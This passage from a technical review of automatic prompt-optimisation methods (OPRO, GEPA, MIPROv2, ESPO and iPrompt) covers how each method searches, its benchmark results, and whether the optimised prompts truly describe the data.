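Two instructions to work step by step differ by 13 points, while "Break this down" and the advice about a deep breath score nearly the same. The prompts in all six rows would suit almost any problem, so a reader who saw only the highest-scoring one would not learn that the data contain school mathematics.

On other tasks, OPRO's prompts did describe the data. For a task about humorous changes to the names of films and artists, one prompt described how changing a letter can make a new word that sounds similar. Its training accuracy was 82%, compared with 64% for an empty prompt. But for a task about when a person could have visited a place, an early prompt gave the correct method, which was to find the time when nobody saw the person elsewhere and then check that the place was open. Its training accuracy was 42%,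 while an empty prompt's was again 64%.

### Textual gradients

A score shows that a prompt did badly but not why. Some methods therefore show the proposer the executor's mistakes, and one meta-prompt quoted in *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers* (2024) includes an instruction to explain why the prompt led to them. ProTeGi (2023) and TextGrad (2024) describe such criticism as a "textual gradient". It shows how to change the prompt, as a gradient shows how to change a model's numerical parameters.

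Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, set out the steps:

1. The executor answers a question, and the program puts the question, the answer and the correct answer into one text.
2. A language model explains how the answer should change to get a better evaluation.
3. The model explains how the prompt should change so that the executor's answers improve in that way.
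4. The model rewrites the prompt accordingly.

Many versions produce several rewrites of the current prompt and test them on a validation set, a group of examples kept for choosing between prompts. A rewrite replaces the current prompt only if it does better.

Melcer and colleagues found little sign that the prompt absorbs information from the training examples, as the analogy suggests it does. They ran the procedure with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operators. In most settings, one request for a better prompt worked about as well as the chain of steps, and wrong labels in the feedback caused no significant loss of accuracy. On the science and arithmetic questions, accuracy rose significantly even when the model improved the prompt without seeing any examples, so that gain cannot have come from patterns in the examples. Feedback did help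 on the arithmetic questions and, in one setting, on the logic puzzles.

### MIPROv2 and GEPA

DSPy is a framework for building programs that call a language model several times, for example to write a search query, summarise the results and answer a question. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes how MIPROv2, one of DSPy's optimisers, works. For each step of the program, MIPROv2 collects candidate instructions and candidate sets of solved examples, 18 of each in its "heavy" setting. A two-step program then has (18 × 18)² = 104,976 combinations, which is too many to try, so MIPROv2 uses Bayesian optimisation. It tries some combinations, uses their scores to estimate which others are promising, and tries those next.

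Agrawal and colleagues developed GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, which also works on programs with several steps but changes only the instructions. It keeps a pool of candidates and repeats the following cycle:

1. Pick a candidate from the pool and run it on a few training examples, three in their experiments.
2. Record the executor's reasoning, its outputs, the scores and any comments from the scoring program, such as a list of documents it failed to find.
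3. Give this record to a language model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites the instruction for one step.
4. Run the new candidate on the same examples. If it does better than its parent, add it to the pool and score it on a separate validation set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the validation set.

GEPA uses Pareto selection to pick a candidate prompt at the start of each cycle. Suppose prompt A gets validation examples 1, 2 and 3 right, prompt B gets only example 4 right, and prompt C gets only example 1 right. A has the best average, but GEPA also keeps B because only B solves example 4. It excludes C because A does at least as well on every example. A leads on three examples and B on one, so GEPA picks A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. This lets the search build on a prompt that does poorly overall but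 solves an example the others don't.

In a test on four tasks, GEPA's selection rule raised average accuracy by 12.4 points over the original prompts. Always improving the best candidate, as TextGrad roughly does, gained 6.1 points, and keeping the top four candidates, much as ProTeGi does, gained 5.1.

In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) compared GEPA with MIPROv2 and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's parameters instead of its prompt. Across six tasks, GEPA beat GRPO by 6 points on average and by up to 19, using up to 35 times fewer rollouts (runs of the program on one example, each followed by scoring). They also report in the abstract a lead of more than 10 points over MIPROv2. That figure fits GEPA's best individual tasks, since the averages in the 2025 version differ by about 7 points. GRPO did better on AIME-2025,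 a set of competition mathematics problems, scoring 38% to GEPA's 32%.

In *Simplicity Goes Far* (November 2026), Chen asked how much of this improvement requires GEPA's more elaborate parts. The comparison method works much like APE. A model writes each prompt after reading a few random examples, and the program keeps the prompt that scores best on validation data. The model never receives an analysis of failures. The table gives average accuracy over the same six benchmarks.

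| Executor and study | Original prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | Simple search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, Agrawal and colleagues | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | – |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Agrawal and colleagues | 53.0 | – | 58.7 | 65.2 | – |
| Qwen3 8B, Chen | 51.1 | – | 57.6 | 62.5 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Chen | 50.2 | – | 56.9 | 61.1 | 61.1 |

The simple search tied with GEPA overall on GPT-4.1 mini and used fewer than half as many rollouts on average. GEPA was 6 points ahead on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and 5 points behind on HoVer, which involves checking claims against several documents. These results mostly come from single runs, so they don't establish a firm ranking.

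On AIME-2025, two methods both scored 48% with GPT-4.1 mini, one with a prompt of 1,339 characters and the other with a prompt of 6,625. The score alone gives no reason to prefer either prompt as an explanation of the problems.

Prompt search may help less when the model running the prompt is stronger. *Compile as Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports no statistically significant gain from structured prompt search on frontier reasoning models. It concludes that better prompts can't make up for knowledge the model lacks.

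### What each method rewards

*Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) observes that recent methods "all optimize the same objective", the expected reward of the model that uses the prompt. They differ in how they choose changes to the prompt. The table applies this comparison to the methods above.

| Method | What the proposer receives | What the method maximises | Does the objective reward truth about the data? |
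|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction induction | Five examples | Nothing; it writes one instruction | No objective, but BERTScore compares the result with verified descriptions |
| APE | Examples | Execution accuracy or log-probability | No |
| OPRO | Examples, past prompts and their scores | Training accuracy | No |
| Textual gradients | Mistakes and written criticism | Validation score, in versions that select | No |
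| MIPROv2 | Material for instructions and solved examples | Validation score of the combination | No |
| GEPA | Reasoning, outputs, scores and comments | Average validation score | No |

GEPA's meta-prompt comes closest to a request for an explanation of the data. It instructs the proposer to look for "niche and domain specific factual information" and write it into the new prompt. This encourages statements about the data, but GEPA selects prompts by their score, so it also keeps false statements that raise the score.

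### Why the prompts are readable

Unlike FluentPrompt's energy function, none of these objectives has a fluency term. The prompts are readable because the proposer is a language model trained on ordinary text, and the search only chooses among the prompts it writes. APE, OPRO and GEPA do not change the proposer's parameters. RLPrompt's proposer was also built on a language model, but training on the reward made its output less like ordinary language.

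An experiment by Agrawal and colleagues shows that readability depends little on the objective. They reversed GEPA's reward to search for prompts that made the executor fail without misstating the task. The resulting prompt was still in plain English. It asked for an answer in the required format and mentioned in passing that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder for the answer instead of filling it in.

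A reader can check a readable prompt against the data, which is impossible with a string like "imentariesariesaryary". But the search has not done this check. The proposer writes fluent sentences whether or not they are true, so a prompt's fluency is no evidence that it is true.

### What the optimisers write

Much of the text in these prompts is about how to answer. Melcer and colleagues think that textual gradients mostly help with task format and general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers within a length limit. The prompts rarely include insights from particular questions.

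Fixing the output format alone can produce a very large gain in accuracy. In *ESPO* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), optimisation raised Qwen3 32B's accuracy on GSM8K from 15.0% to 91.4%. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to fixing a mismatch in the output format. The initial score therefore understated what the model could already do, and the better prompt added no new information about the mathematics.

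Warnings are also common. One meta-prompt, reproduced in *TextResNet* (2026), requires each new prompt to be "stricter than the original", so prohibitions are likely to accumulate. A warning can raise accuracy even if it is false. Melcer and colleagues used logic puzzles in which the solver must work out which of several characters tell the truth, and the right answer for a character is sometimes "unknown". One of the most successful prompts included the claim that the puzzles "are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". When Melcer and colleagues tested the prompt's eight parts separately, the part with this false claim had a clear effect on accuracy.

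They traced the claim to a batch in which the executor had answered "unknown" every time. Feedback written by another language model wrongly stated that one puzzle had a definite answer for every character, and later steps turned this mistake into a general rule. The rule helped because the executor answered "unknown" too readily, and most of those answers were wrong. When the feedback used the real answers, the prompts usually gave milder advice, such as trying several approaches before answering "unknown". This advice described the puzzles more accurately but worked less well, because the executor often still answered "unknown" too soon.

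Some optimised prompts contain checkable claims about data. The GEPA prompt for writing a second search query on HotpotQA states that the documents from the first search often cover only one of the things a question asks about, and that the missing documents tend to concern connected or broader topics. Its example is a question about a whole region when the first document covers one parish. An analyst could test these claims on the dataset. GEPA tests only the whole prompt, so its score cannot be used to tell which claims are true, or even which ones helped.

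### Which edits go with better accuracy?

Gong and Wen (May 2026) studied individual revisions in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*. They collected about 20,000 pairs of successive prompts, but their main analysis uses only the 2,095 from DSPy runs with MIPROv2. GPT-4o rated the prompts on 12 features, including clarity, politeness, "extraneous load" (redundant or irrelevant information) and "metacognition" (encouragement to monitor one's own reasoning). For each feature and each of five groups of tasks, Gong and Wen compared the change in accuracy after revisions that increased the feature with the change after other revisions.

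Optimisers don't make revisions at random, so the comparison needs adjusting. Gong and Wen estimated how likely each revision was, given the prompt's earlier state, and gave more weight to unlikely revisions. This makes the two groups more alike in the respects that Gong and Wen measured.

Of the 60 associations, 11 were significant at the 5% level, compared with about three expected by chance. Two survived a correction for the number of tests, both on sequential tasks, such as joining the last letters of several words. Revisions that added extraneous load were associated with accuracy 6.0 points lower, and those that added metacognition were associated with accuracy 6.2 points higher.

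A second analysis searched the inserted text for certain phrases, and 2 of its 15 associations with accuracy remained significant after correction. Instructions such as "make sure to" and "do not" were associated with a loss of 10.3 points in mathematics, and demands for brevity or simplicity with a loss of 8.3 points in logic. The mathematics result comes largely from one dataset, and average accuracy in mathematics started at 97%, so it had far more room to fall than to rise.

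These results are observational. An optimiser may add warnings because a prompt is already failing, and it often changes several things at once. The 17,708 pairs from TextGrad and GEPA check only the direction of some effects, without the full adjustment. One of these checks is hard to reconcile with a main result, because adding words went with higher accuracy on sequential tasks, although word count was meant as a proxy for extraneous load. The study gives some evidence that the best kind of edit depends on the task. It can't show whether accurate descriptions help, because none of the 12 features records whether a prompt is true of the data.

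### Longer prompts without better accuracy

When each round of feedback concerns a few mistakes, the easiest response is to add a rule for them. In its meta-prompt, *SAGE* (2026) tells the proposer to keep every existing rule and add to them, though it also warns against bloat. On FiNER, one of its benchmarks, the prompt grew to about 12,000 tokens and did poorly on test data. On AppWorld, another benchmark, the same method produced the shortest prompts of those compared, at about 1,500 tokens, because its analysis of the errors identified a specific fix.

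*Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) describes a similar pattern on the HotpotQA and Formula benchmarks, where most of the gain came early and the prompts kept growing after performance levelled off. *TextReg* (2026) calls part of the problem "rule narrowing": the prompt gathers rules that fix a few training examples but don't apply more widely, and it does worse on inputs unlike the training data.

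Liu and colleagues measured the problem in GEPA, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as executor on seven benchmarks. They deliberately started with bad prompts, such as an instruction to lean towards "negative" when classifying tweets. GEPA's final prompts averaged 1,878 characters and 70.9% accuracy, while prompts from their own method, ESPO, averaged 1,004 characters and 74.7%. This tests recovery from bad instructions, so the gap may be different when the starting prompt is reasonable.

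GEPA's prompt for the tweets has accumulated caveats instructing the model to watch for sarcasm, negation, emoji, rhetorical questions and the word "but", and to double-check ambiguous cases. Each caveat is sensible, but together they barely describe how the labels depend on the tweets. ESPO's shorter prompt scored 74.8%, compared with 68.6% for GEPA's.

Liu and colleagues also ran GEPA with a limit on prompt length. The prompts became 38% shorter and average accuracy barely changed (70.9% to 71.0%), so most of the benefit did not depend on the extra text. But accuracy on HotpotQA fell by 4.2 points, which suggests that some of the longer prompt's content was useful there.

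Noisy scores add to the problem, because with about ten candidates and 30 validation examples, a long prompt can come first by luck. Chen's simple search had the same weakness. With GPT-4.1 mini on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, the prompt it chose scored 96.7% on the validation examples but only 51.5% on the test set. A rule that fits a small validation set may therefore not predict new answers well, let alone be true.

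Some optimisers now remove text from prompts. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), a language-model agent revising prompts for AIME found that domain-specific additions raised accuracy on the training problems but lowered it on the validation problems, and it simplified the prompt for the rest of the run. ESPO groups all the training errors into a few patterns, writes some candidates by merging or deleting rules, and repeatedly resamples the validation examples to find which candidate wins most often. This favours prompts whose accuracy is stable, which can include prompts containing a short false rule.

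## How does iPrompt search for an explanation, and how often does it find one?

The optimisers described so far search for prompts that raise accuracy, and any true statement about the data in those prompts is a by-product. iPrompt uses much the same parts to search for such a statement directly. Singh and colleagues maximise the sum of log-probabilities that defined ŝ, restrict S to fluent strings, and judge the result mainly by whether it describes the data.

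As in APE, the candidate prompts are fluent because a language model writes them. There are too many fluent strings to score them all, so iPrompt searches locally, repeatedly altering the best candidates it has.

### The loop on the addition data

In most of the experiments, GPT-J was both proposer and executor. This model dates from 2021 and has 6 billion parameters and no instruction training. For pairs such as "2 5 → 7", the search runs as follows:

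1. The program gives GPT-J a few solved examples followed by the word "Prompt:", and GPT-J continues the text. Several samples might yield "Combine the numbers", "Return the output", "Sum in order" and "Compute the output".
2. The program places each candidate with one unsolved example at a time and records the log-probability that GPT-J gives to the correct output. "Combine the numbers" and "Sum in order" do best, so it drops the other two.
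3. The program cuts each survivor at a random point, which might leave "Combine the" and "Sum". GPT-J sees solved examples again and writes new endings, such as "Combine both arguments", "Sum the numbers" and "Sum all inputs".
4. The program scores the new candidates as in step 2 and continues until the score stops improving. It might end with "Sum the numbers".

"Return the output" is true of any dataset, but it doesn't help GPT-J choose between adding and multiplying, so it scores poorly. Informative prompts therefore score higher than empty ones, at least when the executor needs the information.

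In the experiments, the program kept eight candidates at each step and had GPT-J write four new endings for each. It also added some fresh proposals to keep the search from getting stuck near its first candidates. All eight candidates had to begin with different tokens, which in early trials gave more varied and interpretable prompts. A penalty on repetition made GPT-J less likely to copy the examples.

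Prompts for the mathematics and language tasks were six tokens long, so many of them break off mid-sentence. The example in Singh and colleagues' released code sets the length to three. iPrompt needs the executor's probabilities but not its gradients, so it uses much less memory than AutoPrompt.

### Do true descriptions score higher?

Singh and colleagues' core assumption was that accurate descriptions make correct outputs more probable. They checked it on four tasks that take two numbers as input: adding them, subtracting them, returning the larger and returning the first. On each task they tried four versions of the prompt "Return the ___ of the inputs", with "sum", "difference", "maximum" or "first" in the blank.

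GPT-J and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did best on each task when given that task's own prompt. The prompts did not work with GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) or GPT-Neo (2.7 billion), so a search that used either model as executor would have had little basis for choosing the true description.

Singh and colleagues write that the large models are accurate "if and only if given the correct prompt". This can't be literally true for every pair of tasks. For example, returning the first number and returning the larger one give the same answer about half the time, so a model that perfectly followed the wrong prompt would still often be right. The published comparison also rescales the accuracies within each task, so it shows which prompt did best but not how well it did.

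A more serious limitation is that every wrong prompt in the check was a true description of another task. The check included no gibberish, vague advice or hints about the format of the answer, all of which a search may come across. The check shows that a large enough executor can use a description to tell four operations apart, which the method needs, but not whether a true description outperforms everything else in S.

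### Recovery of known patterns

Singh and colleagues tested how well iPrompt recovers known patterns, using 40 datasets. Ten were mathematical, such as squaring a number or finding its place in the Fibonacci sequence. Ten were language tasks from a collection they call Allen NLI, such as naming a country's capital or currency. The other 20 were tasks from Honovich and colleagues. Singh and colleagues compared iPrompt with AutoPrompt and with single-pass generation, in which GPT-J reads some examples and writes a prompt without any search.

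The iPrompt paper uses three measures of how often the search finds an explanation. The simplest is keyword match, the share of datasets for which the top-ranked prompt contains one of a few keywords chosen for that task. For addition, the keywords are "add", "sum" and "+".

The second measure, mean reciprocal rank, also gives credit for correct prompts lower in the ranking. A dataset scores 1 if its highest-ranked prompt with a keyword is in first place, and 1/4 if that prompt is in fourth place. The measure is the average of these scores over all datasets, so two datasets with scores of 1 and 1/4 would give 0.625.

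For the third measure, four doctoral students in machine learning with no other part in the study compared each top prompt with the true description. They rated how interpretable and accurate the prompt was on a scale from 1 to 5, and Singh and colleagues converted the average rating to a percentage.

| Datasets | Measure | iPrompt | AutoPrompt | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Keyword match (%) | 60 | 13 | 3 |
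| | Mean reciprocal rank | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| | Human rating (%) | 60 | 25 | 20 |
| Allen NLI | Keyword match (%) | 37 | 7 | 1 |
| | Mean reciprocal rank | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| | Human rating (%) | 56 | 21 | 25 |
| Instruction induction | Keyword match (%) | 28 | 8 | 1 |
| | Mean reciprocal rank | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| | Human rating (%) | 42 | 21 | 23 |

iPrompt did best on every measure, but on the last two groups its top prompt usually lacked any of the right words. Nor was a correct prompt always close behind. On the instruction-induction tasks, the 72% of cases in which the top prompt failed must have had an average reciprocal rank of about 0.1, equivalent to tenth place. An analyst who didn't already know the answer would have had no way to pick out the tenth prompt.

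Singh and colleagues do not explain how they converted the ratings to percentages. If they divided them by five, the lowest possible score is 20%, and iPrompt's 60% on mathematics means an average rating of 3 out of 5. This would fit the single-pass generation scores, which are at or just above 20%.

The prompts themselves show what these numbers mean. These are some of the top-ranked ones:

| Actual task | iPrompt | AutoPrompt | Single pass |
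|---|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers | Create a function named 'sum | >:Returns Adding togetherFont accomplish | n>2 m1 |
| Square a number | Input number and return its square | Cal impl qApplySquare fiat | Write a program or function to |
| Return the first of two numbers | Find first digit of given number | Binding decode wr detect shortest numeric | When was Python added to Ubuntu |
| Name a country's capital | Which city is the capital and | Ang Suppose AUTHthe beh Assassins | France, England or the UK |
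| Translate English into German | You are a lawyer practicing in | H prob Hyper Forthe | This is an example of input |

A keyword match accepts "Create a function named 'sum" because it mentions the operation, although it is an unfinished programming exercise and doesn't describe the data. A person would probably guess the pattern from it. If the match ignores capitalization, it would also accept AutoPrompt's string for addition, since "Adding" contains "add". A match on "first" would accept "Find first digit of given number", although the task is to return the first of two numbers.

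Only the prompt for squaring is a complete and accurate description. iPrompt returned "Are you a vegetarian?" for the task of deciding whether a dish is vegetarian, which has the right topic but asks about a person instead of a dish. It returned "Are these pairs of integers prime" for recognising prime numbers, although each input is a single number. The words about a lawyer are fluent but have no visible connection with German.

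Part of iPrompt's lead over AutoPrompt may be due to AutoPrompt searches that stalled. Singh and colleagues started AutoPrompt from a row of the token "the", and most of those tokens seem never to have changed in some of its final prompts, such as "spendingthethethethe" for the task of finding the larger of two numbers.

### When the executor cannot do the task

Singh and colleagues state that iPrompt cannot recover a task's description if the executor cannot solve the task. In their plot of recovery against GPT-J's accuracy with the correct prompt, iPrompt did well on the tasks that GPT-J could do. But GPT-J could not do many of the tasks. Even with the correct prompts, its accuracy averaged only 54.0% on mathematics and 9.0% on the Allen NLI tasks.

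Yet iPrompt's top prompt contained a keyword for 37% of those Allen NLI datasets, so it can recover an explanation even when accuracy is low. One likely reason is that the search scores prompts by log-probability. If a prompt raises the probability of "Dakar" for Senegal from 0.001 to 0.1, the score improves a lot, even if another word is still more probable and the answer counts as wrong. The proposer is also given the examples and may identify a list of countries and capitals without the executor's help.

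Recovery also varied between models of about the same size. Singh and colleagues repeated the tests with Galactica, a 2022 model for scientific text with 6.7 billion parameters. iPrompt's keyword match was 34% on the Allen NLI tasks, close to its result with GPT-J, but only 12% on mathematics, compared with 60% with GPT-J. It was 7% on instruction induction, slightly below AutoPrompt's 9%.

iPrompt was also tested on 54 datasets that each contain two groups of texts. The answer is "yes" for one group and "no" for the other, so a good explanation would state how the groups differ. With Galactica, keyword match was 4% for iPrompt and 5% for single-pass generation, so the search brought no benefit.

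GPT-J's prompts for these datasets suggest what went wrong. Many are about the answers instead of the texts, such as "tweet mentions yes" and "ends with 'no'. No". The score compared the correct answer with every token in the vocabulary, not just with the other label. A prompt that mentions "yes" or "no" probably makes both answers more likely, which raises the score without separating the groups. If so, iPrompt's search was maximising its objective properly, and the prompts' fluency did not prevent the problem.

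### Which steps the method needs

Singh and colleagues removed or changed one step at a time and measured recovery by mean reciprocal rank. These were separate runs, so the values for the full method differ from those above.

| Version | Mathematics | Allen NLI |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.557 | 0.278 |
| Proposer sees no outputs | 0.539 | 0.255 |
| Proposer sees no inputs | 0.463 | 0.244 |
| Proposer sees neither | 0.400 | 0.015 |
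| Executor sees solved examples during reranking | 0.071 | 0.152 |
| No repetition of the loop | 0.075 | 0.050 |

On the mathematics tasks, the proposer doesn't need to see the data. GPT-J often proposes common operations anyway, and the right one can then be identified by its score. Since the data affect the result only through the score in this version, this is good evidence that the score carries information about the pattern. On the language tasks, a proposer with no examples rarely mentions capitals or synonyms, so there is usually no suitable candidate to select.

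To recover an explanation, the search needs an executor that depends on the prompt. It does worse when the executor is also given solved examples, because the executor can work out the task from those instead. Given "2 5 → 7" and "3 1 → 4", for example, it can work out that it should add, whatever the prompt contains. Good and bad prompts then get similar scores, so the ranking depends much less on how well each prompt describes the pattern. Singh and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the wording of a prompt matters less as the number of examples grows.

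The executor's size also mattered more than the proposer's. With GPT-J in both roles, mean reciprocal rank over 20 tasks was 0.418. Replacing the proposer with a 1.3-billion-parameter model lowered it to 0.399, while replacing the executor instead lowered it to 0.211. This fits the check on the four arithmetic tasks, in which smaller models could not use a correct description.

Without repeating the loop, iPrompt almost never recovered the description, so GPT-J rarely wrote a good one on its first attempt. Most of the improvement in the score came in the first fifth of the run.

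### Transfer to other models

A prompt that works because of its meaning should also help other models that understand it. In the 2023 version of their paper, Singh and colleagues present accuracy with other executors as a sign of how well a prompt captures the pattern. The table gives the accuracy (%) of prompts they found with GPT-J.

| Datasets | Executor | No prompt | AutoPrompt | iPrompt | Correct description |
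|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GPT-J | 16.3 | 41.6 | 51.5 | 54.0 |
| | OPT 6.7B | 8.4 | 18.9 | 19.3 | 12.7 |
| | GPT-NeoX 20B | 8.5 | 23.2 | 54.4 | 76.1 |
| | GPT-3 175B | 28.4 | 40.8 | 62.1 | 76.0 |
| Allen NLI | GPT-J | 2.0 | 1.9 | 4.7 | 9.0 |
| | OPT 6.7B | 7.9 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 10.7 |
| | GPT-NeoX 20B | 4.0 | 5.6 | 14.2 | 31.0 |
| | GPT-3 175B | 7.7 | 2.7 | 11.7 | 37.6 |

On mathematics, iPrompt led AutoPrompt by 10 points with GPT-J, 31 with GPT-NeoX and 21 with GPT-3. Singh and colleagues infer that fluent prompts describe the data more generally. The larger models also did much better than GPT-J when given the correct descriptions, as one would expect if they were better at using meaning.

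OPT is an exception. With OPT as the executor, both searches found prompts that worked better on mathematics than the correct descriptions did.

On the Allen NLI tasks, iPrompt's prompts gave GPT-3 only 4 points more than no prompt, while the correct descriptions gave it 30 points more. This matches the low recovery on these tasks.

RLPrompt's gibberish also worked with other models, so transfer is weaker evidence for an explanation than it may appear. AutoPrompt's strings for mathematics raised GPT-3's accuracy by 12 points, although only 13% of the top ones contained a keyword. The fact that the gap widened with larger models supports iPrompt's explanations more than transfer does.

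### Three scientific datasets

Singh and colleagues then applied iPrompt to scientific data, using Galactica for chemicals and proteins and GPT-J for brain scans.

The chemical data came from Tox21, which records whether compounds are toxic to 12 biological targets. For each target, the inputs were compound names, and the answer was "Yes" for compounds toxic to that target and "No" for those toxic to none of the 12. The top prompt contained the letters "tox" in 67% of the runs, and the mean reciprocal rank was 0.83. One typical prompt was "Answer yes if the compound is toxic, and Otherwise answer NO".

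Galactica might write about toxicity regardless of the data, so Singh and colleagues also did a null run, repeating the search with empty inputs and outputs. In 36 attempts, no prompt contained "tox". The word therefore came from something in the data.

The null run removed the compound names as well as the labels, so it can't show that the mention of toxicity came from the relation between compounds and answers. A model given chemical names followed by "Yes" and "No" might produce "toxicity" simply because people often ask whether chemicals are toxic. Running the search on real names with shuffled answers would have distinguished between these explanations. A prompt that reversed the answers would also count as correct if it contained the letters "tox". The same word counted as correct for all 12 targets, so the experiment can't show whether iPrompt could distinguish one kind of toxicity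 from another.

The protein task was harder because the inputs were raw sequences of hundreds or thousands of amino acids. One dataset contrasted proteins labeled "Cytoplasm" in the Swiss-Prot database with those labeled "Membrane", and the other contrasted "RNA-binding" with "ATP-binding" proteins. Each group had 100 proteins, and Singh and colleagues ran the search 12 times per dataset. The table gives averages with standard errors.

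| Measure | Cytoplasm or membrane | RNA- or ATP-binding | Null run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.20 ± 0.08 | 0.08 ± 0.04 | 0.03 ± 0.01 |
| Keyword in the top 5 | 0.25 ± 0.13 | 0.17 ± 0.11 | 0.05 ± 0.05 |
| Keyword in the top 20 | 0.83 ± 0.11 | 0.33 ± 0.14 | 0.23 ± 0.09 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that iPrompt identified the right keywords better than the null run for both datasets. The top-20 result for cytoplasm and membrane is convincing. For the binding proteins, the difference between 0.33 and 0.23 is well within the margin of error, and the other two differences are not much clearer. Even the cytoplasm and membrane result means only that a relevant word usually appeared somewhere among 20 prompts. A biologist could use such a list for ideas to test, but not as an explanation.

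The brain data have no known correct explanation. One person listened to about two hours of autobiographical stories in a functional MRI scanner, which records activity in tens of thousands of small regions called voxels. Singh and colleagues followed a 2016 study by the neuroscientist Alexander Huth and others in fitting each voxel with a model that predicts its response from the words in the stories. They then listed the 15 words that most excited each voxel according to its model. For the best-predicted voxel, these included "sheet", "cardboard", "copper", "wire" and "paper".

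iPrompt looked for one word that names the category to which the listed words belong. Each voxel's dataset consisted of 15 reorderings of its list, so that the result would not depend on the order. Over the 15 best-predicted voxels, the most frequent categories were material, color, surface, text and fabric. The 2016 study had grouped the words into 12 categories, which people labelled by hand, and Singh and colleagues were looking for plausible categories beyond those.

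To check the new categories, Singh and colleagues used GPT-J to estimate how probable each one was for the word lists of the 10,000 best-predicted voxels, then mapped the results onto the brain. All five maps were smooth, meaning that neighbouring voxels had more similar values than they did after the researchers shuffled the values among the voxels. The smoothness can't come from location information, because neither the voxel models nor GPT-J had any. Singh and colleagues take this to mean that the brain represents something about these categories and that iPrompt captured at least part of it.

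The smoothness of the maps supports the word lists, since lists that were mostly noise would give noisy maps. But it is a weak test of whether the category names are right. Nearby voxels respond to similar words, partly because the scanner blurs their signals together, so their lists are similar. Any label whose probability depends on the list would therefore tend to give a smooth map, even a wrong label such as "things sold in a hardware shop". The data also come from a single person.

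A stronger test is to predict what will excite a voxel and then scan again, as *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (2024) describes. After obtaining explanations for 500 voxels per person, the researchers chose 17 and had GPT-4 write a story with a paragraph designed to excite each one. People then heard the stories in the scanner. If a voxel's explanation is wrong, its paragraph should have no special effect, whereas a map could be smooth even if an explanation were wrong.

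### iPrompt and APE

Singh and colleagues posted iPrompt in October 2022, and Zhou and colleagues posted APE in November. The two methods use very similar search loops and differ mainly in their aims and tests.

| | iPrompt | APE |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A sentence that explains the data | A prompt that raises accuracy |
| Proposer and executor | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | Mainly InstructGPT, 175 billion parameters |
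| Score | Log-probability of the correct outputs | Execution accuracy by default |
| Revision of good candidates | New ending after a random cut | Paraphrase, not used by default |
| Main test | Agreement with a known description | Accuracy on new inputs |

Repeating the loop was essential for iPrompt but helped APE little. One reason is probably that APE's proposer, InstructGPT, often wrote a good instruction at once. On six tasks, 64 samples were enough to match human-written prompts. The kind of revision may also matter. APE asked for variations that kept the meaning, so revising a false description would produce another false one. iPrompt cuts a prompt short and writes a new ending, which can change what the prompt states.

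The two groups also got different results when they showed the executor solved examples during scoring. iPrompt's recovery rate on mathematics fell almost to zero. Zhou and colleagues found that scoring with examples worked about as well as scoring without them, or slightly better, for prompts that would later appear alongside examples. These findings are compatible because Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy, and a prompt can score well on accuracy without describing the task when examples already make the task clear.

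The rhyming task shows how much the choice of score can matter. Zhou and colleagues report that four of the five instructions APE selected for this task were to repeat the input word. Their accuracy was almost perfect because the scoring accepted any rhyme, and every word rhymes with itself. But repeating the input misdescribes the data, which contain pairs such as "sing" and "ring". A score based on the probability of the recorded output, such as iPrompt's, should penalize the instruction, because an executor that repeats "sing" is less likely to output "ring". However, iPrompt's own prompts for rhyming, such as "Mind vs Glee! There", described the data no better.

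Singh and colleagues designed iPrompt to find prompts that explain data, but they also used it to raise accuracy on sentiment datasets. Later work often treats it as another prompt optimiser.

### Later use and re-evaluation

In *Tree Prompting* (Morris, Singh and colleagues, 2023), several of the people behind iPrompt used it to build a classifier in the form of a decision tree. At each branching point, a language model responds to a prompt, and its answer determines which prompt comes next. Most of the prompts consisted of solved examples, which Morris and colleagues describe as hard to interpret. To get a readable tree for film reviews, they ran iPrompt separately at each branching point, on the reviews that reached it. GPT-4 proposed the prompts and GPT-J scored them. A person can follow how such a tree reaches a decision, but the researchers did not test whether its prompts were true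 of the reviews.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared iPrompt with Auto-Instruct, their own method for choosing instructions, using text-davinci-003, a later GPT-3 model. They called iPrompt the best existing method of its kind and judged it only by the quality of the executor's outputs. The table gives average scores for overlap with a reference answer on 91 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, and accuracy on 27 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard.

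| Instruction | Super-NaturalInstructions | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.03 | 51.18 |
| Written by people | 60.94 | 50.30 |
| iPrompt | 57.08 | 50.46 |
| iPrompt, given a description of the task | 61.13 | 50.82 |
| Random choice among generated instructions | 61.61 | 50.88 |
| Auto-Instruct | 64.35 | 52.04 |

iPrompt did no better than an empty instruction. But Zhang and colleagues gave it only three examples on which to rank its candidates, too few for a reliable choice. The executor also saw those three examples with every test question, and in that setting even human-written instructions added little or nothing. The result shows that iPrompt is a poor way to raise accuracy when data are scarce. It gives no indication of how often the instructions described the tasks correctly.

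Recovery rates also depend on how hard the tests are. *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (2023) describes SASC, a method for the related problem of explaining a function that takes a text and returns a number. SASC recovered the right explanation for 88% of 54 such functions, but a simple baseline did so for 75%. On iPrompt's mathematics tasks, the simplest baseline scored 3%, so SASC's 88% and iPrompt's 60% are not comparable.

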